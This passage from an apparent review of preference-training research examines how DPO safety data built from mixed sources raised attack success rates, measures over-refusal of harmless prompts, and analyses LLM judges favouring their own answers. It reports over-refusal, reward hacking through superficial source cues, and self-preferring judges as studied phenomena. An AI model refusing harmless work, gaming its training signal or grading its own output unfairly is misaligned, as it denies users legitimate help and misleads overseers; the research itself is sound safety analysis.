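Human-written summaries can be compared more closely with model text because the TL;DR dataset has both for the same posts. GPT-4 usually preferred the summaries from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model to the human-written ones, so by GPT-4's judgment, a model can surpass the human writers in its training data. But the researchers did not train a version without the human summaries, so it is unknown how much those summaries contributed to the result.

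The experiment in which one source was always preferred is probably the most useful guide for developers who want to add human writing. A common plan is to pay people for excellent answers and always mark them as better than the model's own. This gives the dataset the same structure as He and colleagues' worst condition, in which off-policy text was always preferred to a fixed set of on-policy responses and the model finished below its starting score. Human answers might do less damage if many people wrote them, since their styles would vary, but the rejected answers would still share the model's style. A safer dataset would let judges choose between human and model answers, and would keep the pairs in which they chose the model's.

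## Effects on harmlessness

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests can collect good refusals from people or a stronger model and mark each one as better than the model's own answer. When He and colleagues built chat data this way, with outside text always preferred, their model scored lower after training than before. Wang and colleagues used the same structure for safety data, and their models gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests on average, almost four times as often as models trained on pairs of their own responses.

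### Seven ways to build a safety pair

Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then with DPO on 10,000 pairs for three epochs, with a beta of 0.1. All seven versions of the DPO data used the same SafeRLHF prompts, so only the responses and labels differed.

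GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers to the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The model's own | Reward model | 16% | 14.3% |
| From a pool of 11 models | From the same pool | Reward model | 30% | 22.2% |
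| Original SafeRLHF chosen | Original SafeRLHF rejected | Human annotators | 27% | 25.7% |
| From a pool of the six trained models | From the same pool | Reward model | 26% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Fixed rule | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | Fixed rule | 50% | 54.8% |
| Original SafeRLHF chosen | The model's own | Fixed rule | 64% | 56.5% |

These results support a narrower conclusion than Wang and colleagues' claim that models learn safety best from their own text. A person or a reward model compared the responses in the first four rows, whereas the source alone decided the label in the last three. The pool of 11 models included GPT-4o and four other large models, yet it gave an average rate of 22.2 per cent, so outside text alone can't explain rates above 50 per cent.

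Self-generated pairs still gave the lowest rate for all six models, averaging 8 points below the larger pool. This may be because a pool can retain cues about which model wrote a response, even when a judge assigns the labels. Curci and colleagues proved that drawing on many models removes a stylistic cue only if the style is unrelated to quality across those models. If GPT-4o refuses more reliably than the smaller models, a reward model will choose GPT-4o's answers more often, and GPT-4o's phrasing will start to predict the label. This can't happen when one model writes both responses.

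### The same chosen responses with a different partner

Two of the datasets take their chosen responses from the original SafeRLHF data. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 27 per cent when these were paired with their original rejected responses, and 64 per cent when the rejected responses came from Llama itself. The other five models show the same pattern, and the increase ranges from 27 to 37 points. The quality of the chosen responses can't explain the increase, and neither can their authorship, since Alpaca models wrote them in both datasets.

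Replacing the chosen response's original partner with an answer from the model being trained made the source predict the label in every pair. It also removed the check on which answer was safer, because the annotators had compared the chosen response with the original partner and never saw the new one.

A hypothetical dataset shows how much the missing check could matter. Suppose 80 per cent of the chosen responses are safe, and 80 per cent of the model's own answers are also safe because SFT has already taught the model to refuse most harmful requests. If the safety of the two responses in each pair is independent, the pairs divide as follows.

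| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 16% |
| Safe | Safe | 64% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 4% |

The dataset's labels favour the harmful answer as often as the safe one, in 16 per cent of pairs each. A judge who compared the answers would reverse the labels that favour the harmful answer, and 32 per cent of pairs would then favour the safe one. Training on pairs with two safe answers can also make a model less safe, as it did with Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals.

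It is also unclear how much harm the fixed rule did. Wang and colleagues' full table of safety results has no row for the SFT models, so it doesn't show whether the last three datasets made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

### Is the problem specific to safety?

The seven ways of building pairs gave nearly the same results on general ability. Each model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness varied by no more than two points across the seven methods. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the problem as specific to safety.

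Results varied by benchmark. On TruthfulQA, all six models scored higher with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than with self-generated pairs, by about 6 points on average. On MMLU, however, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37 per cent with GPT-4o's responses, 43 with its own and 47 with the original pairs.

More importantly, these benchmarks are normally multiple-choice tests, which show little about how a model writes. Safety tests evaluate full answers, as do the chat benchmarks on which He and colleagues' fixed source rule did so badly. The contrast between safety and general ability may therefore come partly from the type of test.

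### Separability and near-zero loss

Wang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model lowers its training loss by learning superficial differences between the responses instead of what makes an answer safe. To test how obvious those differences were, they trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier converts a weighted sum of a response's features into a score between 0 and 1. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, nearly all the chosen ones scored close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0. When both came from the model itself, the scores overlapped.

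The GPT-4o pairs also made the DPO loss fall quickly to a very low level. This could prevent a model from learning about safety, because a pair with a large margin has little influence on training. If learning to recognise GPT-4o's style is enough to widen the margin, the pair loses its influence before the policy has learnt anything from the difference between refusing and complying. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a similar process in the safety training of reasoning models, though with supervised and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. There, formatting and trigger words predict the right response so well that the loss collapses before the model has learnt to recognise harmful intent.

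Wang and colleagues also plotted each model's attack success rate against the classifier's loss for six of the seven datasets, leaving out the original pairs. Models did best when the two columns were moderately difficult to separate and worst when they were very easy to separate. Models also did less well when separation was very difficult, perhaps because the responses hardly differed in safety.

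This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot can't show which property of the three datasets with a fixed rule caused the harm. All three pair outside text with the model's own, which likely makes them among the easiest to separate, but their labels are also unchecked. Good safety data should also be fairly easy to separate, since one response refuses and the other complies. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, found that 89 per cent of the responses with apologetic words in its safety preference data were the chosen ones. A classifier could do well on such data by detecting apologies, regardless of who wrote the responses.

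Near-zero loss can also occur without mixed sources. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three unsuccessful attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, which used on-policy data, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet its freely generated answers did not change, even on prompts from the training set. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two fixed texts. If a compliant opening is still much more probable than a refusal, the model may never generate the refusal, even though training has made it more probable.

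### Controls for length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial difference responsible. They took the dataset with original chosen responses and self-generated rejected ones, and removed one difference at a time:

- For length, they matched the average length of the chosen and rejected responses, because the self-generated ones were much longer.
- For format, they deleted list symbols, speaker names and leftover input and output tags.
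- For relevance, GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed the prompt, and they kept only pairs with equal ratings.

The attack success rate was 51 per cent without any control, 49 with the length control, 60 with the format control and 53 with the relevance filter. The 51 per cent figure matches Llama 2 7B's result, so these results probably come from that model alone. With 100 test requests, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so none of the controls clearly changed the rate.

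The failure of these controls doesn't rule out source cues. Suppose five unrelated cues each point to the right label in 70 per cent of pairs. A majority vote among them is right 84 per cent of the time. After one cue is removed, the other four are still right 78 per cent of the time if a coin flip settles ties. Wang and colleagues removed each difference separately and matched only the average length, so individual pairs could still differ in length. The results are also consistent with unchecked labels being the main problem, because none of the controls tested which answer was safer.

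### How far to trust the attack success rates

The large differences in the main table are unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap of 37 points between the two datasets that share their chosen responses is almost three times its margin of error. The gap of 11 points between self-generated and original pairs is about equal to its margin of error, but the difference is in the same direction for all six models. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's HH data and again found that self-generated pairs gave the safest models.

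The choice of measure is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues also scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases and counting an attack as successful if they found none. On this measure the pool of 11 models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for self-generated pairs. The pool did better for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. For Mistral 7B v0.3 trained on its own responses, the rate was 68 per cent when scored by keyword search and 3 per cent when scored by GPT-4o.

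GPT-4o is probably more accurate than the keyword search, which counts a harmless answer as a successful attack if it is evasive, confused or a refusal in unusual words. But GPT-4o may also be too strict, since it gave the worst possible score to one published answer that only restated in general terms what the requested program should do. The three datasets with a fixed rule come last on both measures, so that result is fairly secure. The claim that self-generated pairs are the safest depends on the judge.

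AdvBench is also a narrow test. Its requests are direct, so it measures refusal of openly harmful requests more than resistance to disguised ones. It can barely register a loss of refusal caused by preference data meant to make a model more helpful. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO to train two versions of a model on ordinary human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Refusal fell by only 1.0 and 1.6 points on AdvBench, but by 11.7 and 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains safe ones.

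### Outside text that made models safer

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-way comparison, but other experiments show that text not written by the model in training can work well. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used the structure that did worst in Wang and colleagues' tests. Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small wrote every chosen response, and the model in training wrote every rejected one. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept only requests that the model had answered unsafely, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one.

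They trained four models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, each on between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. Attack success fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, even though the topics and types of attack in the test did not appear in training. For three of the four models, most of the drop came within the first 2,000 pairs. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers and agreed with human raters 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed among themselves.

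So always choosing responses from the same source doesn't necessarily ruin safety training. When every pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, a policy can learn the safety difference as well as the style. This makes unchecked labels a more likely explanation for Wang and colleagues' worst results, although the studies differ in other ways. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from finished assistants that already had safety training, and they did not test self-generated chosen responses, which might have worked even better.

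In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used DPO to train three finished assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on SafeRLHF pairs. The average attack success rate fell from 41.1 to 2.7 per cent on one kind of adversarial prompt and from 28.8 to 1.7 per cent on another. In a separate test on the smallest model, pairs selected for a clearer contrast worked better than the original pairs. DPO can therefore produce good safety results without self-generated text.

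Using the model's own responses is not sufficient either, since the pairs of refusals that damaged Razin and colleagues' model came from the model itself. That model already refused most unsafe prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had only just finished SFT. Their answers may have been more varied, allowing a reward model to pick a safe and an unsafe one.

### Why filtered DPO does not contradict these results

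Morimura and colleagues improved harmlessness with a mixture of original HH responses and responses from their own SFT model, and fDPO improved it further. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' warning about mixed sources, but the two mixtures are almost certainly structured differently.

The average reward scores show how Morimura and colleagues combined their harmlessness data. Chosen responses average −3.142 in the original pairs and −4.164 in the generated ones, while rejected responses average −4.622 and −5.455. If a quarter of the complete pairs are original and the rest generated, the averages should be

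$$0.25(-3.142)+0.75(-4.164)\approx-3.91, \qquad 0.25(-4.622)+0.75(-5.455)\approx-5.25$$

The three mixtures average −3.91 for chosen responses and −5.25 for rejected ones. If Morimura and colleagues had paired original responses with generated ones and used the gold reward model to select the chosen response, more of the chosen responses would have come from the better source, and the gap between the two averages would have been wider.

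Both responses in each pair of the mixture therefore come from the same source, so no pair shows which source to prefer. The closest equivalents among Wang and colleagues' datasets are the original pairs and the self-generated ones, which both did far better than the datasets with a fixed rule. The results are hard to compare directly, though, because Morimura and colleagues did not measure attack success.

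### When every chosen response is a refusal

The only direct comparison of human-written and self-generated refusals comes from the Chinese video company Bilibili. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the company's Index-1.9B, an older chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The company tried two kinds of safety pair, both with the SFT model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. The chosen response was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the SFT model generated using a system prompt that instructed it to refuse.

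The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a loss of abilities it had learnt earlier. According to Li and colleagues, the self-generated refusals had neither effect, so they used those. They attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}(y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right)$$

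where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The human-written refusals had a high perplexity under the SFT model.

This explanation is plausible. When training raises the log-probability of a token with probability $p$, it increases that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The increase is about ten times larger for a token with a probability of 1 per cent than for one with a probability of 90 per cent. Training on unfamiliar wording therefore changes the model more, which could disturb other abilities.

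Li and colleagues give no refusal rates, no measure of forgetting and no count of the safety pairs among their 100,000 or more preference pairs. They report in-house scores for the final model, which used self-generated refusals. Its overall score rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 after DPO, while its knowledge score fell from 2.218 to 2.123. They don't report the same scores for the approach they rejected, which used human-written refusals, so readers can't tell how much worse it was.

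The published example suggests that generic wording may also be a cause. In response to a request for help with a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a short apology that would fit any question. The self-generated one explains why the request is harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. A model that learns the general apology can easily repeat it after a harmless question, whereas a refusal about viruses would fit few other questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this explanation. In supervised training with 256 to 2,048 safety examples, models that learnt only the reasons for refusing made fewer false refusals than models that learnt refusal statements, with or without reasons. A fair test of the effect of authorship would need human-written refusals that explain their reasons as fully as the model's do.

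Training on text the model didn't write doesn't always cause forgetting. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on responses from a smaller model. This caused no catastrophic forgetting, though the gains were much smaller than with the model's own text.

Index-1.9B refused too much after training on outside text, while Wang and colleagues' models refused too little. The chosen responses can explain the difference. In Bilibili's safety data for Index-1.9B, every chosen response was a refusal, so the model learnt to refuse. In the SafeRLHF data that Wang and colleagues used, the chosen response was only the better of two answers and was not always a refusal.

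### Measuring and reducing over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for example, uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Wang and colleagues include no such test in their tables, and a multiple-choice benchmark wouldn't detect over-refusal. Some of the apparent advantage of self-generated pairs could therefore come from models that refuse too readily.

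In studies that measure both safety and over-refusal, safer models often refuse more harmless requests. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised over-refusal on XSTest from 20.5 to 27.7 per cent, equivalent to 18 more refusals in 250 safe prompts. Further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions lowered over-refusal to 17.5 per cent, but the success rate of the first kind of attack rose from 2.7 to 43.6 per cent. The extra training seems to have made the models more willing to answer in general without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

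How often a model refuses harmless prompts after training also depends on the model and the amount of data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured this with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. Llama 3.1 70B, their safest model, refused more than 20 per cent of them after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. When they expanded the data to 50,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35 per cent of the main set and 70 per cent of a harder subset. Qwen2.5 72B showed no such increase, even with 100,000 pairs. They counted refusals by keyword, so these figures could include some errors.

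Over-refusal also occurs without DPO. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), supervised training on refusals written by GPT-4o made two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resist more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that merely looked toxic rose above 20 per cent. Refusals became more likely early in training, even for ordinary prompts.

Newer studies increasingly report refusals of harmless prompts separately from refusals of toxic ones. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for Gemma 4 12B, trained with DPO under five random seeds. It also distinguishes safety from refusal, since an answer can be safe without being a refusal. OpenAI built this distinction into training when it replaced the refusal training used for o3 with "safe completions" for GPT-5 Thinking (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*,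 2025).

Developers who keep training on refusals can reduce over-refusal by adding harmless requests to the data, but the effect depends on which requests they add. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to models learning to associate refusal with harmless features of harmful prompts. Harmless examples that shared these features reduced over-refusal most, but less similar examples gave lower attack success rates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, whose main aim was to resist attacks, advise against mixing harmless requests into safety data at all.

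## Self-preference and how it is measured

Language models assigned many of the preference labels in the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness and judged most of the results. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. The resulting errors all favour the judge's own text, and they enter the training data when its judgments are used as DPO labels.

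Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, define the bias with the Bradley–Terry model. When a model compares its own response with another model's, let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality and $b$ the extra score that the judge gives its own response. Then

$$P(\text{judge picks its own response}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

A judge with self-preference has a positive $b$. An unbiased judge, with $b = 0$, still picks its own response more than half the time if that response is better. Experimenters see only the verdicts, which depend on $\delta + b$, so they need separate evidence about quality to measure the bias.

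### Four effects that resemble self-preference

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones. Most of this preference was justified, because the other seven judges also gave its answers the best average rank of any model, at about second place. But Opus was also biased, ranking its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, which is nearly the largest difference possible for answers that already average about second place.

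A judge may also favour familiar text, meaning text that has low perplexity for the judge. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this preference is hard to separate from self-preference. The two would conflict if the judge compared an oddly worded answer of its own with an equally good but formulaic one by a person, because a judge that favours familiar text would pick the person's answer. In ordinary cases it would pick its own, so familiarity is better seen as a possible cause of self-preference than as an alternative to it.

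When a model compares its own text with human writing, a general preference for model-generated text looks the same as self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that GPT-4o strongly favoured its own résumé summaries over human-written ones, but picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. A comparison with only the human-written summaries would have made GPT-4o look strongly self-preferring.

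The last effect is a bias towards length or format. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. If a model writes long answers and, as a judge, rewards length more than other judges do, it will rank its own answers higher than they do, even if it treats equally long answers by others the same way. Cutting all the answers to the same length would test this, but could also change their quality by removing useful content.

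### A judge that picks its own answer 70 per cent of the time

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 prompts and picks its own 70 times, while independent judges pick them 60 times. The raw self-win rate $W$ is 0.70, which says little because the answers may be better than the other model's. Chen, Wang and colleagues subtract the rate $G$ from gold judgments, verdicts that stand in for the truth:

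$$D = W - G = 0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$$

The judge picks its own answers 10 percentage points too often. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a prediction for equally good answers. If the quality gap is the same in every pair, $\delta$ is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and $\delta + b$ is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. The bias $b$ is then 0.442, and the judge would pick its own answer σ(0.442), or 61 per cent, of the time when both answers are equally good.

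The same 10 points can come from very different judges. Let $w$ be the share of its better answers that the judge picks, and $h$ the share of its worse answers that it picks. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure how much more often the judge agrees with people when they favour its answer than when they favour the other one:

$$E = w - (1-h)$$

| | Judge that usually recognises quality | Judge that ignores quality |
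|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer when it is better (60 pairs) | 60 | 42 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse (40 pairs) | 10 | 28 |
| Self-win rate, $W$ | 70% | 70% |
| Difference from independent judges, $D$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in agreement, $E$ | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Even these figures don't prove that authorship matters, because the judge may rate the other model's style lower. One can check by replacing the judge's answers with a third model's answers that did equally well against the same opponent. If the judge picks those as often as it picked its own, it has no special preference for its own.

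Random mistakes can also look like self-preference. They pull a self-win rate towards 50 per cent, so they can't raise it from 60 to 70, but they can raise one that should be below 50. If a weak model deserves to win only 5 per cent of comparisons and picks winners at random, $D$ is 45 points without any self-preference.

### GPT-4 and the perplexity explanation

A study by Wataoka and colleagues that first appeared in 2024 used human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 per cent of the time. When they preferred the other model's, it agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, and three of the others underrated their own responses.

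However, $D$ is only 2.3 points on the same counts, since people picked GPT-4's response in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs and GPT-4 picked it in 2,012. The two measures differ so much because GPT-4's responses rarely lost, which makes $E$ very sensitive to errors in the human votes. Suppose GPT-4's response is truly better in 90 of 100 pairs and people vote wrongly a tenth of the time. They will vote against GPT-4 in 18 pairs, and half of those votes will be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with only nine of the 18, so its $E$ would be 0.49. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had a large bias.

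Wataoka and colleagues proposed that perplexity explains self-preference. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether these four had written the responses themselves. The researchers concluded that judges prefer their own responses because the text is familiar to them. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, so they did not test the explanation on it.

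In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour responses from their own family. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judged responses from all four, but no model judged its own responses. Comparing how each judge treated different families, Qwen favoured its own by 16 points and Yi not at all, but these figures also reflect quality, because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. On this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the average for all four families was 6.7.

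Judges gave tokens of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. Adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61 per cent, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the preference but probably not all of it, and a statistical adjustment can't prove that familiarity is the cause.

Rewording the responses can also weaken the bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own responses by 7.2 points, down from 18.7.

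### Authorship labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed model-written wording. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

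After adjustment for selection quality and judge strictness, the models scored their own selections 0.003 points higher than other selections, which is not a detectable difference. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including them raised the difference to 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant once the analysis allowed the bias to vary between judges.

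Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, since each model should find its own selections familiar. But they did not measure perplexity, and the models had not written any of the sentences, so if self-preference comes from familiar wording, it should disappear here.

A bias returned when selections were labelled. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. For research proposals, the label also raised the overall score, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

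Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite. Showing the judges the models' names reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. The two results are compatible if a judge doesn't reliably connect a product name with itself. Hiding names is not enough to prevent self-preference, because most of the bias in the medical rankings was present when the names were hidden.

### How much of the preference is earned

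Mathematics, factual questions and programming allow a more direct test because an answer is right or wrong. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, when the strongest Qwen and Llama models picked their own answers, those answers were correct about 97 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively. But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86 per cent of the time.

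A strong model can vote for most of its own wrong answers and still be right in nearly all its votes for itself, because it is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and it always picks those answers. If it also picks 34 of its 40 wrong answers, 97 per cent of its votes for itself are still correct. Reasoning step by step before giving a verdict reduced the votes for wrong answers.

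Chen, Wang and colleagues used open-ended prompts and took their gold judgments from three other models. These judgments agreed with people's on 74 of 100 test pairs. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers, picking them 52.3 per cent of the time, while the gold judges picked them 54.5 per cent of the time. Its opponent picked them 50.0 per cent of the time, so comparing only the two models could suggest that Qwen favoured itself. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the difference between how often a model picked its own answers and how often the gold judges did fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

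### The sceptical reply

A judge that got a question wrong may fail to recognise a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this accounts for most reported self-preference. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If $s(y)$ is the judge's probability of voting for answer $y$ over the reference, the excess due to authorship is

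$$\Delta = s(y_{\text{own}}) - s(y_{\text{other}})$$

In repeats of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were still statistically significant. Results differed greatly between judges.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
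|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model voted for worse answers about half the time, whoever wrote them, which is no better than chance. Its large bias in Chen, Wang and colleagues' study therefore probably came from poor judgment rather than self-preference. The control also reverses the trend with size on AlpacaEval, where larger Qwen models make fewer mistakes but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers.

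Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that large models favour their own wrong answers still holds, but in a weaker form. Qwen2.5 72B's 20-point excess comes from only 20 mathematics problems, but the model had a similar excess on 50 MMLU questions. A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because it solves the problem again and makes the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this using only replacements with the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent, though less precise.

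The estimated same-family effect also hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality using two researchers' blind verdicts on 248 pairs. But the researchers had agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so they could have missed some differences in quality.

### Equal-quality pairs and fixed answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. This classification matched human groupings in 79.8 per cent of deliberately difficult cases.

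Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, and a win counted only if it picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1 per cent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline from these figures to get biases of +0.307 and −0.229. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of others.

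The baseline cannot remove general preferences for length and style, although it is meant to. To compute it, researchers have the judge compare two other models' answers and count how often it picks a designated target in both orders. Either answer can be the target, so a consistent judge picks the target half the time on average, whatever style it prefers. If a model always writes the longest answer and always picks the longest answer, its measured bias is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even if authorship has no effect on its choices. Some of the reported biases, in either direction, may therefore be style preferences.

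Yang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the measured bias of strongly biased judges by an average of 31.5 per cent.

Ansari and colleagues avoid the need to find equal pairs by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to an answer by model $j$, and $J$ is the number of judges, the bias is

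$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B beat only 18.8 per cent of competitors in its own rankings, but still placed its answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Removing the list of marking criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

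This is strong evidence that current judges favour their own answers more than other judges do, and differences in answer quality can't explain this preference. It does not show which judge is right, since doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. It also does not show whether a judge favours its answers because it wrote them or because it prefers their style.

The choice between scores and ranks can change whether a judge appears to favour its own answers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own answers slightly lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 0.65 places higher. A judge's overall strictness affects its scores but not its ranks.

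### When the other text is human-written

Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then choose between its own summary and the human-written one. After adjustment for length, wording and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. A bias of 82 points means that a model picks its own summary 91 times out of 100. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even when human annotators preferred the human-written ones.

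The pattern was much weaker when these three models compared their own summaries with each other's. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own, and Llama showed little preference. When quality was measured by human annotations, none of the biases between models was significant. However, only 18 annotators covered all the comparisons, and one estimate of 13 points had a confidence interval from −22 to 47. The study is therefore much better evidence that models favour model-written text than that they favour their own. A judge with no self-preference could still label most human-written responses as rejected.

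In simulated hiring rounds, applicants whose summaries were written by the judging model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. The simulation did not include summaries by other models, so applicants might have gained as much by using a different chatbot.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered its bias from 82 to 61 points. Adding two small Llama models and taking a majority vote lowered it to 30. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have lowered it to 41, so much of the reduction may come from making the verdicts more random.

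## How DPO could reinforce self-preference

When a judge favours its own text, the harm may be limited to one evaluation. The bias matters more when developers use the judge's verdicts as DPO labels, because the trained model may then write more in the style the judge favours. That model may also write or judge the responses for another round of training. Self-preference can grow through this loop only if four conditions all hold.

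### The feedback loop step by step

1. The judge rates text like the policy's own above its true quality. The judge may be the policy itself, an earlier copy or another model from the same family. This step fails for many models, including the nine of 20 that favoured other models' answers in the tests by Yang and colleagues.
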